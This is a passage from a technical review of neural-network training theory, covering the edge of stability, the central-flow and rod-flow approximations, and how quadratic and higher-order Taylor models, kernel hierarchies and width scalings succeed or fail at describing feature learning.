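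dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here σ² is the average of x². The curvature stays exactly at 2/η only if σ² = 2α/β, which equals the steady displacement in the earlier theory. Substituting this value removes the component of ∇L along ∇S, so the weights move only in directions that leave the curvature unchanged. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a matrix replaces σ².

The derivation is heuristic, but its predictions are accurate. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the weights stayed close to the central flow for the whole run, and σ² matched the measured size of the oscillations. Gradient flow, the path that training would take with infinitely small steps, moved steadily away from the real path after the curvature reached 2/η. The loss falls smoothly along the central flow, and the oscillations account for the ups and downs in the real loss.

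Several papers from 2026 give this stronger support. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow for a minimal example by separating three timescales. The weights cross the centre of the oscillation at every step, the oscillation grows and shrinks over many steps, and its centre drifts more slowly still. Central flow averages over the first two timescales. Rod flow averages over only the first, by tracking the midpoint of two successive weight vectors and the distance between them. It also evaluates the gradient at both vectors instead of using a Taylor series.

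*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) describes the oscillation's centre, direction and size with three coupled equations. These equations also reproduce the swings in curvature when training first reaches the edge. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives rod flow and central flow from one function of two successive weight vectors, and extends central flow to momentum and Adam.

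### Why the curvature rises

All of these theories explain why the curvature stops at 2/η, but they explain much less about why it rises that far. Damian and colleagues assume that α is positive, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues state that progressive sharpening still has no theoretical explanation. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier work.

Litman argues that gradient descent is forced towards the limit from any starting point. Let dₖ be the change in the weights at step k and cₖ a weighted average of the curvature along that step. The change in the loss at each step is exactly −½|dₖ|²(2/η − cₖ), and adding up all the steps gives

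Σₖ |dₖ|²(2/η − cₖ) = 2 × (total fall in the loss)

The loss can only fall by a finite amount, so if the steps stay long enough for the sum of |dₖ|² to grow without limit, cₖ must come arbitrarily close to 2/η or exceed it. In experiments at four learning rates, the weighted average of cₖ converged to 2/η.

The argument is correct, but its condition fails in the part of training that needs explaining. With small steps, the loss falls by about |dₖ|²/η at each step, so the right-hand side is about 2/η times the sum of |dₖ|². The formula then requires only that the average of cₖ be close to zero compared with 2/η, which is true whether or not the curvature is rising. The formula therefore cannot explain why the VGG network's curvature rose more than 350-fold in a run that never reached the edge.

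Quadratic models partly explain the rise in curvature. In f = uv, the kernel grows whenever the output has to grow, and in the random models, larger residuals make the curvature accelerate upwards on average. But the second-order expansion of the two-class network around its initial weights did not reproduce the rise, so in that network it depended on changes in the second derivatives, which a quadratic model holds fixed.

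## How the second-order approximation fails as weights move

When Agarwala and colleagues expanded their two-class network around its initial weights, the quadratic model missed the rise in curvature. Any Taylor model can fail this way because it matches the network at one point and generally gets worse as the weights move away. The quadratic model's error depends on how far the weights move and on the network's third derivatives. If the activation function has a kink, the error also depends on changes at the kink that derivatives don't measure.

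### How large the error can be

Suppose the weights move in a straight line from θ₀ to θ₀ + δ. Taylor's theorem limits the gap between the network's output f and the output g of its second-order Taylor model:

|f − g| ≤ (M/6)|δ|³

Here M is the largest third derivative of f in any direction, at any point on the line. Doubling the distance raises the bound eightfold. The effective features are first derivatives of the output, so the bound on their error, (M/2)|δ|², grows with the square of the distance.

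Both bounds compare f and g at the same weights. If we train the two models separately, errors in the features also cause their weights to diverge, so their outputs can differ by more than the bounds.

M is smaller in wider networks. In the network with one hidden layer from the first section, f = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢσ(wᵢx), each weight affects only its own unit, so M is of order 1/√m. Over a fixed distance, the error therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m. It usually shrinks faster, because the bound covers the worst case, in which only one weight changes. In lazy training, each of the m weights moves by about 1/√m. The cubes of these changes add up to about 1/√m, and the factor of 1/√m in front of the sum brings the error to order 1/m.

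In *Taylorized Training*, Bai, Krause and colleagues (2020) proved a general version for two-layer networks with a smooth activation and trainable inner weights. If the network and its Taylor model of order k both train in very small steps, their outputs differ by at most order m^(−k/2), where m is the number of hidden units. Ignoring constant factors, with 10,000 units this is 0.01 for the linear model, 0.0001 for the quadratic model and 0.000001 for the cubic model. The constant factors may grow exponentially with training time, and the theorem covers only a fixed period. The corresponding theorem for linear models covers all of training, but its proof relies on the kernel staying constant.

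*Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* (2022) proves that wide networks become linear in their weights within any fixed distance of the initial weights, even if their connections form an irregular pattern, as long as there are no loops. For several types of wide network, gradient descent stays within a fixed distance of the initial weights throughout training.

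In a catapult, width alone no longer guarantees that the quadratic model is accurate because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the weights move farther in wider networks. They travel a distance of order √m, so the error bound is of order (1/√m) × (√m)³ = m and grows 100-fold when the width m goes from 100 to 10,000. If every weight moves by order 1, the actual error can be of order √m, which is as large as the output at the peak of the catapult. The quadratic model can still be accurate in some networks. For example, it is exact at any distance for a two-layer linear network, whose third derivatives are all zero.

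### Depth multiplies the weights together

A deep network multiplies weights from many layers, and a product of many factors grows faster than any quadratic function. The simplest example is a chain of L layers with one unit each, no activation and the same weight w in every layer. For an input of 1, the output is w^L. The table shows the expansion of this output around w = 1, evaluated at w = 2.

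| Layers L | True output | Quadratic model | Cubic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 26 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 176 |

With five layers, the quadratic model gives 1 + 5 + 10 = 16, half the true output. The third derivative is 60w², which reaches 240 at w = 2, so the error bound is 40, and the actual error is 16.

The quadratic model fails after smaller weight changes when the chain is deeper. If w rises to 1.1, the quadratic model of a 5-layer chain gives 1.600, and the true output is 1.611. For a 50-layer chain, it gives 18, and the true output is 117.

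The quadratic model's error is larger for the features than for the output. With five layers, the derivative of the output rises from 5 to 80 as w goes from 1 to 2, but only to 25 in the quadratic model. The kernel is the square of this derivative, so the model underestimates the kernel about tenfold at w = 2.

Training can partly hide the error. If the target is 32, the quadratic model fits it perfectly by moving its weight to 2.53 instead of 2. But its kernel there is about 1,265, compared with 6,400 for the real chain, so it overestimates the largest stable learning rate at the solution by a factor of five. An error like this would make a quadratic model miss a rise in curvature. The quadratic model also cannot fit some small targets, because its output never falls below 0.375. For example, it cannot fit a target of 0.2, which the real chain reaches at w ≈ 0.72.

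Depth also weakens the guarantees for wide networks. Liu and colleagues bound the second derivatives of a network with L hidden layers by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√m, up to logarithms, but has a large factor in front:

L(L²c^(2L) + Lc^L + 1)

Here c limits how much any layer can magnify a small change. For c = 1, the factor is 14 with two layers and 1,110 with ten. For c = 2, it is 146 with two layers and about a billion with ten. These numbers come from a worst-case proof and probably exaggerate the effect in typical networks, but they show why a theorem about the infinite-width limit may not help with a deep network of practical size.

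### Saturation limits how far a series can reach

For a chain of five layers, we could fix the approximation by adding terms up to the fifth order, after which it would be exact. This does not work for an activation such as tanh, which levels off at 1 for large positive inputs and at −1 for large negative ones. Its Taylor series around zero is

tanh(u) = u − u³/3 + 2u⁵/15 − 17u⁷/315 + …

The series converges only for |u| < π/2 ≈ 1.57. Beyond that, adding terms makes the approximation worse:

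| Highest power kept | Approximation at u = 1 | Approximation at u = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.667 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 3.60 |
| 7 | 0.746 | −3.31 |
| 9 | 0.768 | 7.89 |
| True value | 0.762 | 0.96 |

The Taylor series of tanh(u) converges over a limited range because tanh(u) becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers iπ/2 and −iπ/2, and a Taylor series converges only up to the nearest such point. For a series around u₀, that point is √(u₀² + π²/4) away. For u₀ = 1 this distance is 1.86, so the series converges for inputs between −0.86 and 2.86.

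A quadratic model has only a few terms, so it cannot blow up in this way, but it handles saturation badly because it replaces tanh with a parabola. Around u₀ = 1, this parabola peaks at u = 1.66 and then falls. At u = 3, it has a value of 0.32 and a slope of −0.86, while tanh has a value of 0.995 and a slope of 0.01. The unit in the quadratic model therefore still responds strongly to changes in its weights, and in the wrong direction, when the real unit has almost stopped responding.

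A unit's input u depends on both its weights and the data, so a modest change in the weights can push u past the limit for unusually large data inputs but not for others. The same bending of tanh caused the mismatch described earlier between tanh networks with large initial weights and their quadratic forms.

### Kinks leave no trace in the derivatives

A two-layer ReLU network exactly matches its second-order Taylor model as long as the same units stay on and the same units stay off. Suppose a unit has outer weight 1, inner weight 0.2 and input 1, so it outputs 0.2. If training lowers the inner weight to −0.3, the real unit switches off and outputs 0, but in the quadratic model it stays on and outputs −0.3. The derivatives at the starting weights don't indicate that a switch is close. All derivatives above the second are zero there, so higher-order Taylor models are identical to the quadratic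 one. The Taylor remainder bound doesn't apply across the switch, because the slope jumps there.

Meltzer and Liu write that higher-order terms are necessary once the weights have moved far. This is true of smooth networks, but a two-layer ReLU network has no such terms. In a deeper ReLU network with L trainable layers and a fixed activation pattern, the output is a polynomial of degree L in the weights, so terms up to order L correct the error from depth but not the error from units switching on or off.

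This error also shrinks as the number of hidden units m grows, but as 1/√m, compared with 1/m for a smooth activation. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden units with outer weights of +1 or −1, the inputs to these units start as standard Gaussian numbers, and there is one training example. Changing the output by 1 through training in small steps shifts the input of each active unit by about 0.01. Roughly 20 active units start within 0.01 of zero and move towards it, so they switch off. An approximation that keeps them on gets the output wrong by about 0.001.

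In a catapult, the shifts can be of order 1 regardless of the network's width. A shift of 1 towards zero would switch off 68% of the active units, which is consistent with the growing sparsity that Meltzer and Liu measured at large learning rates.

### Taylor models of orders one to four

Practical networks combine many layers with nonlinear activations, so finding out how much each extra Taylor term helps takes experiments. In 2020, Bai and colleagues trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and trained each one's Taylor models of orders one to four from the same initial weights. Two of the classifiers were four-layer convolutional networks with 128 and 512 channels, and the other two were 16-layer residual networks of different widths.

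They computed each term by repeatedly differentiating the network along the direction in which the weights had moved. All five versions of a network used the same optimiser settings and random batches, with cross-entropy loss and a learning rate that fell tenfold twice during training. Of four candidate initial learning rates, they used the largest at which the real network trained stably. The table gives the final test accuracies.

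| Network | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Quartic | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 128 channels | 41.3% | 61.6% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 49.0% | 70.1% | 75.3% | 76.2% | 85.9% |
| Residual, narrow | 50.2% | 65.8% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 88.1% |
| Residual, wide | 55.3% | 71.7% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 91.7% |

The quadratic term helps most, closing 41% to 57% of the gap between the linear model and the network. The cubic term adds 5 to 8 points and the quartic term at most 3, which leaves the quartic models 10 to 13 points behind the network. The shrinking gains suggest that a few more terms in the expansion around the initial weights would not close the gap, although Bai and colleagues did not test higher orders.

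They also compared where the models ended up, because accuracy does not show whether two models learned the same thing. They computed the cosine similarity between the approximate model's change in weights since the start of training and the real network's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They did the same for the changes in outputs on test images. The next table shows the results for the quadratic model of the smaller convolutional network after 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, at a constant learning rate.

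| Training setting | Quadratic model's accuracy | Network's accuracy | Similarity of weight changes | Similarity of output changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scaling, learning rate 0.1 | 59.9% | 77.5% | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Standard scaling, learning rate 0.01 | 49.0% | 58.8% | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Tangent-kernel scaling, learning rate 0.1 | 31.8% | 32.6% | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Jacot and colleagues used the tangent-kernel scaling in the last row, which keeps each weight close to its starting value. The quadratic model matches the network almost perfectly there, but the network learns very little. In the first row, the network learns much more, and the two sets of weights move in nearly perpendicular directions. Their similarity of 0.08 is still far above chance, since two random directions among 447,000 weights would typically have a similarity of about 0.0015.

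Bai and colleagues point out the same pattern in earlier work on linear models. The best documented linearised network of finite width reached about 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the real network trained under the same settings reached only about 70%. The approximations are most accurate under conditions poorly suited to training a good classifier.

Using four times as many channels made little difference. With otherwise identical settings, the similarity between the quadratic model's outputs and the network's rose from 0.78 to 0.79, while the accuracy gap grew from 14 to 17 points. Higher-order models did better at matching how far each layer moved. The quartic models roughly reproduced the pattern across layers, unlike the linear models.

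These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they cover only small image classifiers and expansions around the initial weights. Later work has moved the expansion point during training.

### Re-expanding along the path

If a Taylor model fails because the weights have moved too far, we can expand the network again around its current weights. In the five-layer chain, a single quadratic expansion predicts 16 at w = 2, where the true output is 32. If we expand again at w = 1.5, where the true output is 7.59, the new quadratic model predicts 28.7 at w = 2, which reduces the error from 16 to 3.3.

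Dividing a path of length R into K equal pieces reduces the remainder bound for each piece to (M/6)(R/K)³. The bounds for all K pieces add up to MR³/(6K²), so using ten pieces makes the total bound 100 times smaller than using one. For linear models, the same argument gives only a tenfold reduction.

Re-expansion also helps with saturation and kinks, because each new expansion uses the current slope of every activation and the current pattern of active units. However, we need the real network at every new starting point, and none of the resulting local descriptions predicts the whole of training from the initial weights.

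In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) used re-expansion to study a transformer language model with 150 million weights, not counting those that convert between words and vectors. They trained it on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and saved its weights after every 10% of training. From each checkpoint, they trained for another 10% of the token budget on an approximation of the loss, keeping the internal state and learning-rate schedule of the optimiser, Adam. They then tested the resulting weights in the real network.

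Despite the title, neither of their approximations is a quadratic model in the sense of a model with a quadratic output. The first replaces the network's output with its linear Taylor model around the checkpoint and keeps the cross-entropy loss. The second also replaces the loss with a quadratic function of the change in the weights, δ:

L(θ₀ + δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + ∇L·δ + ½ δᵀGδ

The matrix G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for squared loss is the first sum in the earlier formula for the loss Hessian, Σᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. The second sum, Σᵢ rᵢ∇²fᵢ, contains the network's second derivatives, and Meterez and colleagues dropped its counterpart for cross-entropy. Keeping that term could let the approximate loss fall without limit in directions of negative curvature, but dropping it means the features stay fixed until the expansion point moves at the next checkpoint. The experiment therefore tests how long a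 linear output remains accurate, but not whether a quadratic output would remain accurate for longer.

The next table shows how long each approximation stayed accurate, as a percentage of the token budget. An approximation counts as accurate while its fall in loss since the checkpoint is within 10% of the real fall. No entry can exceed 10, because each continuation ended after 10% of the budget. The batch size is the number of 1,024-token sequences per training step.

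| Starting point | Batch 1: linear output | Batch 1: quadratic loss | Batch 64: linear output | Batch 64: quadratic loss | Batch 1,024: linear output | Batch 1,024: quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
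| 60% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Early in training, both approximations fail almost immediately. Late in training, they can stay accurate for a tenth of the training budget, which is about 290 steps at the largest batch size and 290,000 at the smallest. The linear approximation of the output usually stays accurate longer than the quadratic approximation of the loss, so the quadratic approximation causes much of the error in the middle of training.

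The late success is partly due to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate rose during the first 10% of training and then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. By the 90% checkpoint it was down to about 13% of the peak, so the weights probably moved much less in the last interval than in earlier ones. In runs with a constant learning rate, the approximations tracked the network very poorly even late in training. Meterez and colleagues suspect the edge of stability is responsible for this. Whatever the cause, the agreement at the end of a normal run doesn't show that the network has become linear over the distances it covered earlier.

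Meterez and colleagues also measured what the dropped term contributes to the curvature. G has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative eigenvalues of the full Hessian must come from that term. After rescaling by Adam's step sizes, the largest negative eigenvalues were about as large as the largest positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. The corresponding directions lay almost entirely in the layers that widen the representation inside each feed-forward block. They think the cause is units that are almost never active, to which Adam assigns very large steps. The network's second derivatives therefore contribute substantially to the curvature in some directions, even though the approximation without them works late in training.

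### Stability of the local approximations

Meterez and colleagues then used the quadratic loss to find out how close training is to instability. They took the checkpoints at 10%, 50% and 100% of training, froze Adam's rescaling of the steps, and multiplied the learning rate and the batch size by factors between ¼ and 4. They ran each combination with ten random orderings of the data, for up to 10% of the token budget. They also removed the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature, because otherwise a single spike made nearly every run diverge.

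At batch sizes of 1 and 64, stability depended mostly on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. Doubling both left a run about as stable as before, so the noise from small batches set the limit. At a batch size of 1,024, stability depended on the learning rate itself, as in full-batch training. The small-batch limit resembles the noise-driven stability limit that Agarwala and Pennington found in random quadratic models.

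The real runs stayed close to these limits for most of training. As the learning rate fell, they moved away from the edge of stability and the curvature began to rise again. The local approximation sometimes diverged at the original settings, but halving the learning rate always made it stable. Meterez and colleagues conclude that most language model training happens within a factor of two of the edge, whatever the batch size. Their evidence comes from one architecture at one size, trained with one optimiser.

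Some results did not fit the usual definition of stability, which requires the average squared distance from the minimum to stay bounded. By that definition, halving both the learning rate and the batch size can never make a stable run unstable, but in some experiments it did. The paper shows how the definition can mislead with a small example in which each step multiplies a weight by 0 or −2, with equal probability. After ten steps, the weight is zero in 1,023 out of 1,024 runs on average. In the remaining run it has grown 1,024-fold, which makes the average squared weight across all runs 1,024 times its starting value. The process is therefore unstable by the usual definition, although almost every run converges.

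The stability results at the 10% checkpoint need more caution than the later ones. The tests at that checkpoint ran for up to 10% of the budget, but the approximation tracked the real network for at most 0.3% of the budget. They show that the local approximation is close to instability at that checkpoint, but the real network's features would have changed long before the tests ended.

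## Which higher-order terms a network needs

Even fourth-order Taylor models fell well short of real image classifiers in the experiments above, and no single order is enough for every network. But for wide networks, theorists can work out which terms matter. Under the scaling of Jacot and colleagues, the effect of each Taylor term shrinks as a known power of the width. The cubic term's effect on the kernel shrinks no faster than the quadratic term's, so a quadratic model of such a network generally omits an effect as large as the one it includes.

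### What a cubic term adds

A cubic model has one more fixed function, Ψ(x), with an entry for every triple of weights. If ψ absorbs the factor ζ, the output is

z(x; θ) = θ·φ(x) + ½ Σᵢⱼ ψᵢⱼ(x)θᵢθⱼ + (1/6) Σᵢⱼₖ Ψᵢⱼₖ(x)θᵢθⱼθₖ

Differentiating twice with respect to the weights gives the effective meta-features:

ψᴱᵢⱼ(x; θ) = ψᵢⱼ(x) + Σₖ Ψᵢⱼₖ(x)θₖ

The effective meta-features of a cubic model depend linearly on θ, just as the effective features of a quadratic model do. The cubic term therefore lets the meta-features change during training and makes the features quadratic in the weights. Roberts and Yaida call Ψ the meta-meta-feature function. With 1,000 weights, it has about 167 million distinct entries.

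A simple example is f = uvw, a chain of three layers with one weight each. Its second derivatives are u, v and w, so they grow with the weights. If one training step raises all three weights from 1 to 1.1, the kernel rises from 3 to 4.39. A linear model predicts no change, the second-order Taylor model predicts 4.32 because it keeps the second derivatives at 1, and the cubic model is exact.

### How the kernel changes to second order

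Let g be the gradient of the output on a single training example, H its Hessian and T its array of third derivatives. Four quantities then describe how the kernel moves:

| Quantity | Symbol | Definition | Highest derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel | K | g·g | First |
| dNTK | μ | gᵀHg | Second |
| Double-Hessian ddNTK | ν | (Hg)·(Hg) | Second |
| Third-derivative ddNTK | τ | Σᵢⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖgᵢgⱼgₖ | Third |

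The names are short for first and second differentials of the neural tangent kernel. With several inputs, each factor can belong to a different one, and the dNTK is then the meta-kernel of the earlier sections. A step of gradient descent moves the weights by −ηrg, which gives

change in K = −2ηrμ + η²r²(τ + ν) + …

change in μ = −ηr(τ + 2ν) + …

In a quadratic model, τ is zero. The dNTK still changes because it contains the features, but at the wrong rate. For f = uvw with all weights at 1, μ = 6, ν = 12 and τ = 6, so τ + 2ν is 30 in the network and 24 in its quadratic model.

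Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, added up these changes over a whole run with very small steps. For one training example with starting residual r₀ and starting kernel K₀, their result reduces to

K_end − K₀ ≈ −2μ(r₀/K₀) + (τ + 2ν)(r₀/K₀)²

Here μ, ν and τ take their starting values. In a wide network, r₀/K₀ is of order 1, so the importance of each term depends on how μ, ν and τ shrink with width.

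### Counting powers of the width

Dyer and Gur-Ari found a simple rule for the average of such quantities over random starting weights. Each quantity is a product of outputs and their derivatives, in which factors share summed indices. We draw a dot for each factor and join two dots if the factors share an index. The average is then at most of order width to the power

(clusters with an even number of dots) + ½(clusters with an odd number of dots) − ½(all dots)

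For the kernel, two dots form one even cluster, so the power is 1 − 1 = 0. For τ, four dots form one even cluster, so the power is 1 − 2 = −1. The dNTK has an average of zero, because reversing the signs of all the output weights reverses its sign. Its product with the starting output has a nonzero average. In that product, four dots form two odd clusters, so the power is ½·2 − 2 = −1.

The rule was checked on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, with 1,000 random starts at each width. For each average, the table gives the fitted power of the width.

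| Average of | Rule's upper limit | Linear network | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| μ times the output | −1 | −0.98 | −1.03 | −1.01 |
| Product of two dNTKs | −2 | −2.05 | −2.01 | −1.99 |
| τ | −1 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −0.98 |

The third row implies that a typical dNTK is of order 1/width. In the tanh network, τ is of the same order, so the dynamics are correct to order 1/width only if they include third derivatives.

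A higher derivative doesn't necessarily bring a higher power of 1/width. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, f = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢσ(wᵢ), lazy training moves each inner weight by roughly vᵢ/√m. Each unit then contributes about vᵢ³/m^(3/2) to the quadratic term, with a random sign, and about vᵢ⁴/m² to the cubic term, where vᵢ⁴ is always positive. With 10,000 units, the quadratic contributions are about 10⁻⁶ each but mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 10⁻⁴. The cubic contributions are only about 10⁻⁸ each, but they also add up to about 10⁻⁴ unless the activation makes them cancel.

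By the same counting, the fourth and fifth derivatives first matter at order 1/width², so a model correct to that order generally needs terms up to the fifth derivative. Dyer and Gur-Ari proved the counting rule for deep linear networks, for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal. For other networks it is a conjecture.

### When the missing term reverses the answer

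Including the third-derivative term can change whether the kernel is predicted to grow or shrink. One example is the network f = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ tanh(wᵢ), with standard Gaussian outer weights, inner weights that start at zero, and a single target y. The kernel starts at 1 on average and μ is zero, so any change in the kernel comes from the ddNTKs. Their averages are ν = 1/m, from second derivatives, and τ = −6/m, from the third derivative.

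The quadratic model has only ν, so it predicts that the kernel rises by 2y²/m, but in the network the kernel falls by about 4y²/m. With 1,000 units and a target of 2, the kernel ends at 1.008 in the quadratic model and at about 0.984 in the network. The quadratic model treats tanh as a straight line, so larger weights always mean larger gradients. In the network, tanh bends as the inner weights grow, which shrinks the gradients.

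Roberts and Yaida's formulas for deep tanh networks without biases give the same reversal. In suitable units, the average of ν is (1/12) × depth/width and that of τ is −(1/4) × depth/width. The sum τ + 2ν is therefore −(1/12) × depth/width, whereas the quadratic model gives +(1/6) × depth/width. These changes are small in wide networks, but a quadratic model can get even their direction wrong.

Deep linear networks are an exception. Roberts and Yaida find that τ contributes nothing at order 1/width, which fits the measured power of −2.01. The quadratic model is therefore correct to that order, even though the network's output has degree higher than two in the weights.

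The ReLU column needs more caution. Derivatives at the starting weights miss the kinks in the ReLU function. Roberts and Yaida also report that the kernel of a deep ReLU network changes by about 1/√width in a training step, which is more than the expansion allows. They conclude that their method cannot describe how such networks train.

Calculating the averages for a particular deep network takes a lot of algebra. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) replaces much of it with diagrams, each of which gives a term of the answer. These diagrams give the coefficient as well as the power of the width, whereas Dyer and Gur-Ari's give only the power. For networks with a smooth relative of ReLU, the first-order formulas matched averages over randomly sampled networks from a width of about 20. That is encouraging for narrow networks, but the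 formulas were compared only at the starting weights, not during training.

*Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (Guillen and Gerken, 2026) extends the diagrams to networks whose initial weight matrices are orthogonal and so preserve lengths. In tanh networks with these weights, the tensors behind the 1/width corrections level off with depth, while with Gaussian weights they keep growing. The depth at which the expansion fails therefore depends on how the weights are initialized.

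### A chain of equations for the kernel

Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, followed the kernel's changes to every order. They considered very small steps on the squared loss averaged over n examples. The tangent kernel K⁽²⁾ determines how the residuals change, a kernel with three inputs determines how K⁽²⁾ changes, and so on:

dr(x₁)/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ K⁽²⁾(x₁, xⱼ) r(xⱼ)

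dK⁽²⁾(x₁, x₂)/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ K⁽³⁾(x₁, x₂, xⱼ) r(xⱼ)

dK⁽³⁾(x₁, x₂, x₃)/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ K⁽⁴⁾(x₁, x₂, x₃, xⱼ) r(xⱼ)

We obtain the next kernel by differentiating the current one with respect to the weights and taking the inner product of the result with the output's gradient on one more example. With a single example, K⁽³⁾ is 2μ and K⁽⁴⁾ is 2(τ + 2ν). Dyer and Gur-Ari derived the same chain of kernels independently.

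The chain has no end, so Huang and Yau cut it at a chosen level p by holding K⁽ᵖ⁾ at its starting value. Cutting at p = 2 gives a constant kernel, as in lazy training, while p = 4 keeps every effect of order 1/m, where m is the width. For deep networks with smooth activations, they proved that K⁽³⁾ and K⁽⁴⁾ start at most at order 1/m, and K⁽⁵⁾ and K⁽⁶⁾ at most at order 1/m², up to logarithmic factors, which matches the counting rule.

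After training for time t > 1, the error in the tangent kernel is roughly (t/√m)ᵖ, ignoring constants and logarithms. With m = 10,000 units and t = 10, this is 0.01 for p = 2 and 0.0001 for p = 4. Adding levels greatly improves accuracy while t is well below √m, but does little to extend the time over which the approximation holds. The theorem also requires t to be less than about √(λm/n), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel matrix.

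Training usually takes longer than that. The time needed to fit the data is about n/λ times a logarithmic factor. With λ = 1, 100 examples and 10,000 units, the guarantee lasts until about t = 10, but training takes until t is several hundred. To cover the whole run, the width must exceed about n^(7/2) for p = 2 (ten million units for 100 examples) and n³ for p = 3 (one million units). Adding more levels doesn't reduce the requirement below n³, because the time limit alone requires that much width.

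Cutting the chain is different from cutting the Taylor series of the output. The model f = uv is exactly quadratic, but its chain never ends, since K⁽³⁾ = 4f, K⁽⁴⁾ = 4K, K⁽⁵⁾ = 16f and so on. The table uses the earlier example, starting from u = 0.5 and v = 1 with a target of 2, trained in very small steps.

| Chain cut at | Kernel at the end of training |
|---|---|
| p = 2 | 1.25 |
| p = 3 | 2.75 |
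| p = 4 | 3.66 |
| p = 5 | 3.93 |
| No cut | 4.07 |

The quadratic model reaches 4.07 because it tracks the weights and recomputes the kernel as they change. The chain tracks only quantities defined on the training examples, so it doesn't need the weights after initialization, but it has to store large kernels. With 100 examples, K⁽⁴⁾ has 100 million entries, although many are equal by symmetry.

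*A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) keeps the kernel, tracks a few large-scale variables, and represents the influence of the higher-order terms statistically, without setting any of them to a constant.

### Scalings in which every order matters

All this counting assumes that features change less and less as the network gets wider. Under the mean-field scaling, they don't. For one hidden layer, this scaling divides the sum over units by m instead of √m, and multiplies the learning rate by m to compensate:

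f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ vᵢσ(wᵢx)

Each unit now has so little influence on the output that its weights must move by order 1 to fit the data. The Taylor term of order k is an average over units of vᵢσ⁽ᵏ⁾(wᵢx)(δᵢx)ᵏ/k!, where δᵢ is the change in wᵢ. This average doesn't shrink with width, so widening the network from 100 units to a million leaves the cubic term about as important as before. No fixed order is therefore enough in general. The exceptions are networks whose output is a polynomial in the weights, such as a two-layer linear network, which is exactly quadratic.

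Standard mean-field scalings do not work well in deep networks. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) notes that they can make signals or gradients vanish, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) lists the difficulty of going beyond two layers as a major drawback. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, found a scaling that works at any depth, called the maximal-update parameterisation. It lets every layer change as much as possible without the outputs or activations diverging as the width grows. It is equivalent to the mean-field scaling when the network has one hidden layer.

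Yang and Hu considered all scalings in which the starting weights, the multiplier of each layer and the learning rate are powers of the width. For tanh and a smooth version of ReLU, they proved that any stable scaling whose output changes during training has one of two infinite-width limits. Either the activations of the last hidden layer change by a finite amount, or the network trains with a fixed kernel. So no scaling in this family has a limit in which the output obeys a higher-order version of the fixed-kernel equation, such as one from a Taylor expansion around the starting weights. A quadratic correction to a fixed kernel can still describe a network of finite width.

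The theorem does not rule out catapults in wide networks, because it fixes the number of training steps while the width grows. A finite change in the kernel does not by itself require higher orders either, because *Neural Quadratic Forms* gives scalings under which the kernel of a quadratic form keeps changing at a finite rate however wide the layer is. Higher orders are needed to match a particular non-polynomial network.

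*Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* (2022) describes a family of scalings that runs from the tangent-kernel scaling to the maximal-update one. Except at the maximal-update end, a network has to get deeper as it gets wider to keep learning features to the same degree.

Yang and Hu also computed the feature-learning limit for two tasks, learning word embeddings and recognising written characters from a few examples. On both, it outperformed the fixed-kernel limit and finite-width networks, which approached its performance as they got wider. This is evidence that the regime where expansions fail is useful.

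### Solving for the kernel without an expansion

*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) derives equations that keep terms of all orders for infinitely wide networks. The parameter γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. At γ₀ = 0 the kernel is constant, and at γ₀ = 1 the equations agree with Yang and Hu's limit.

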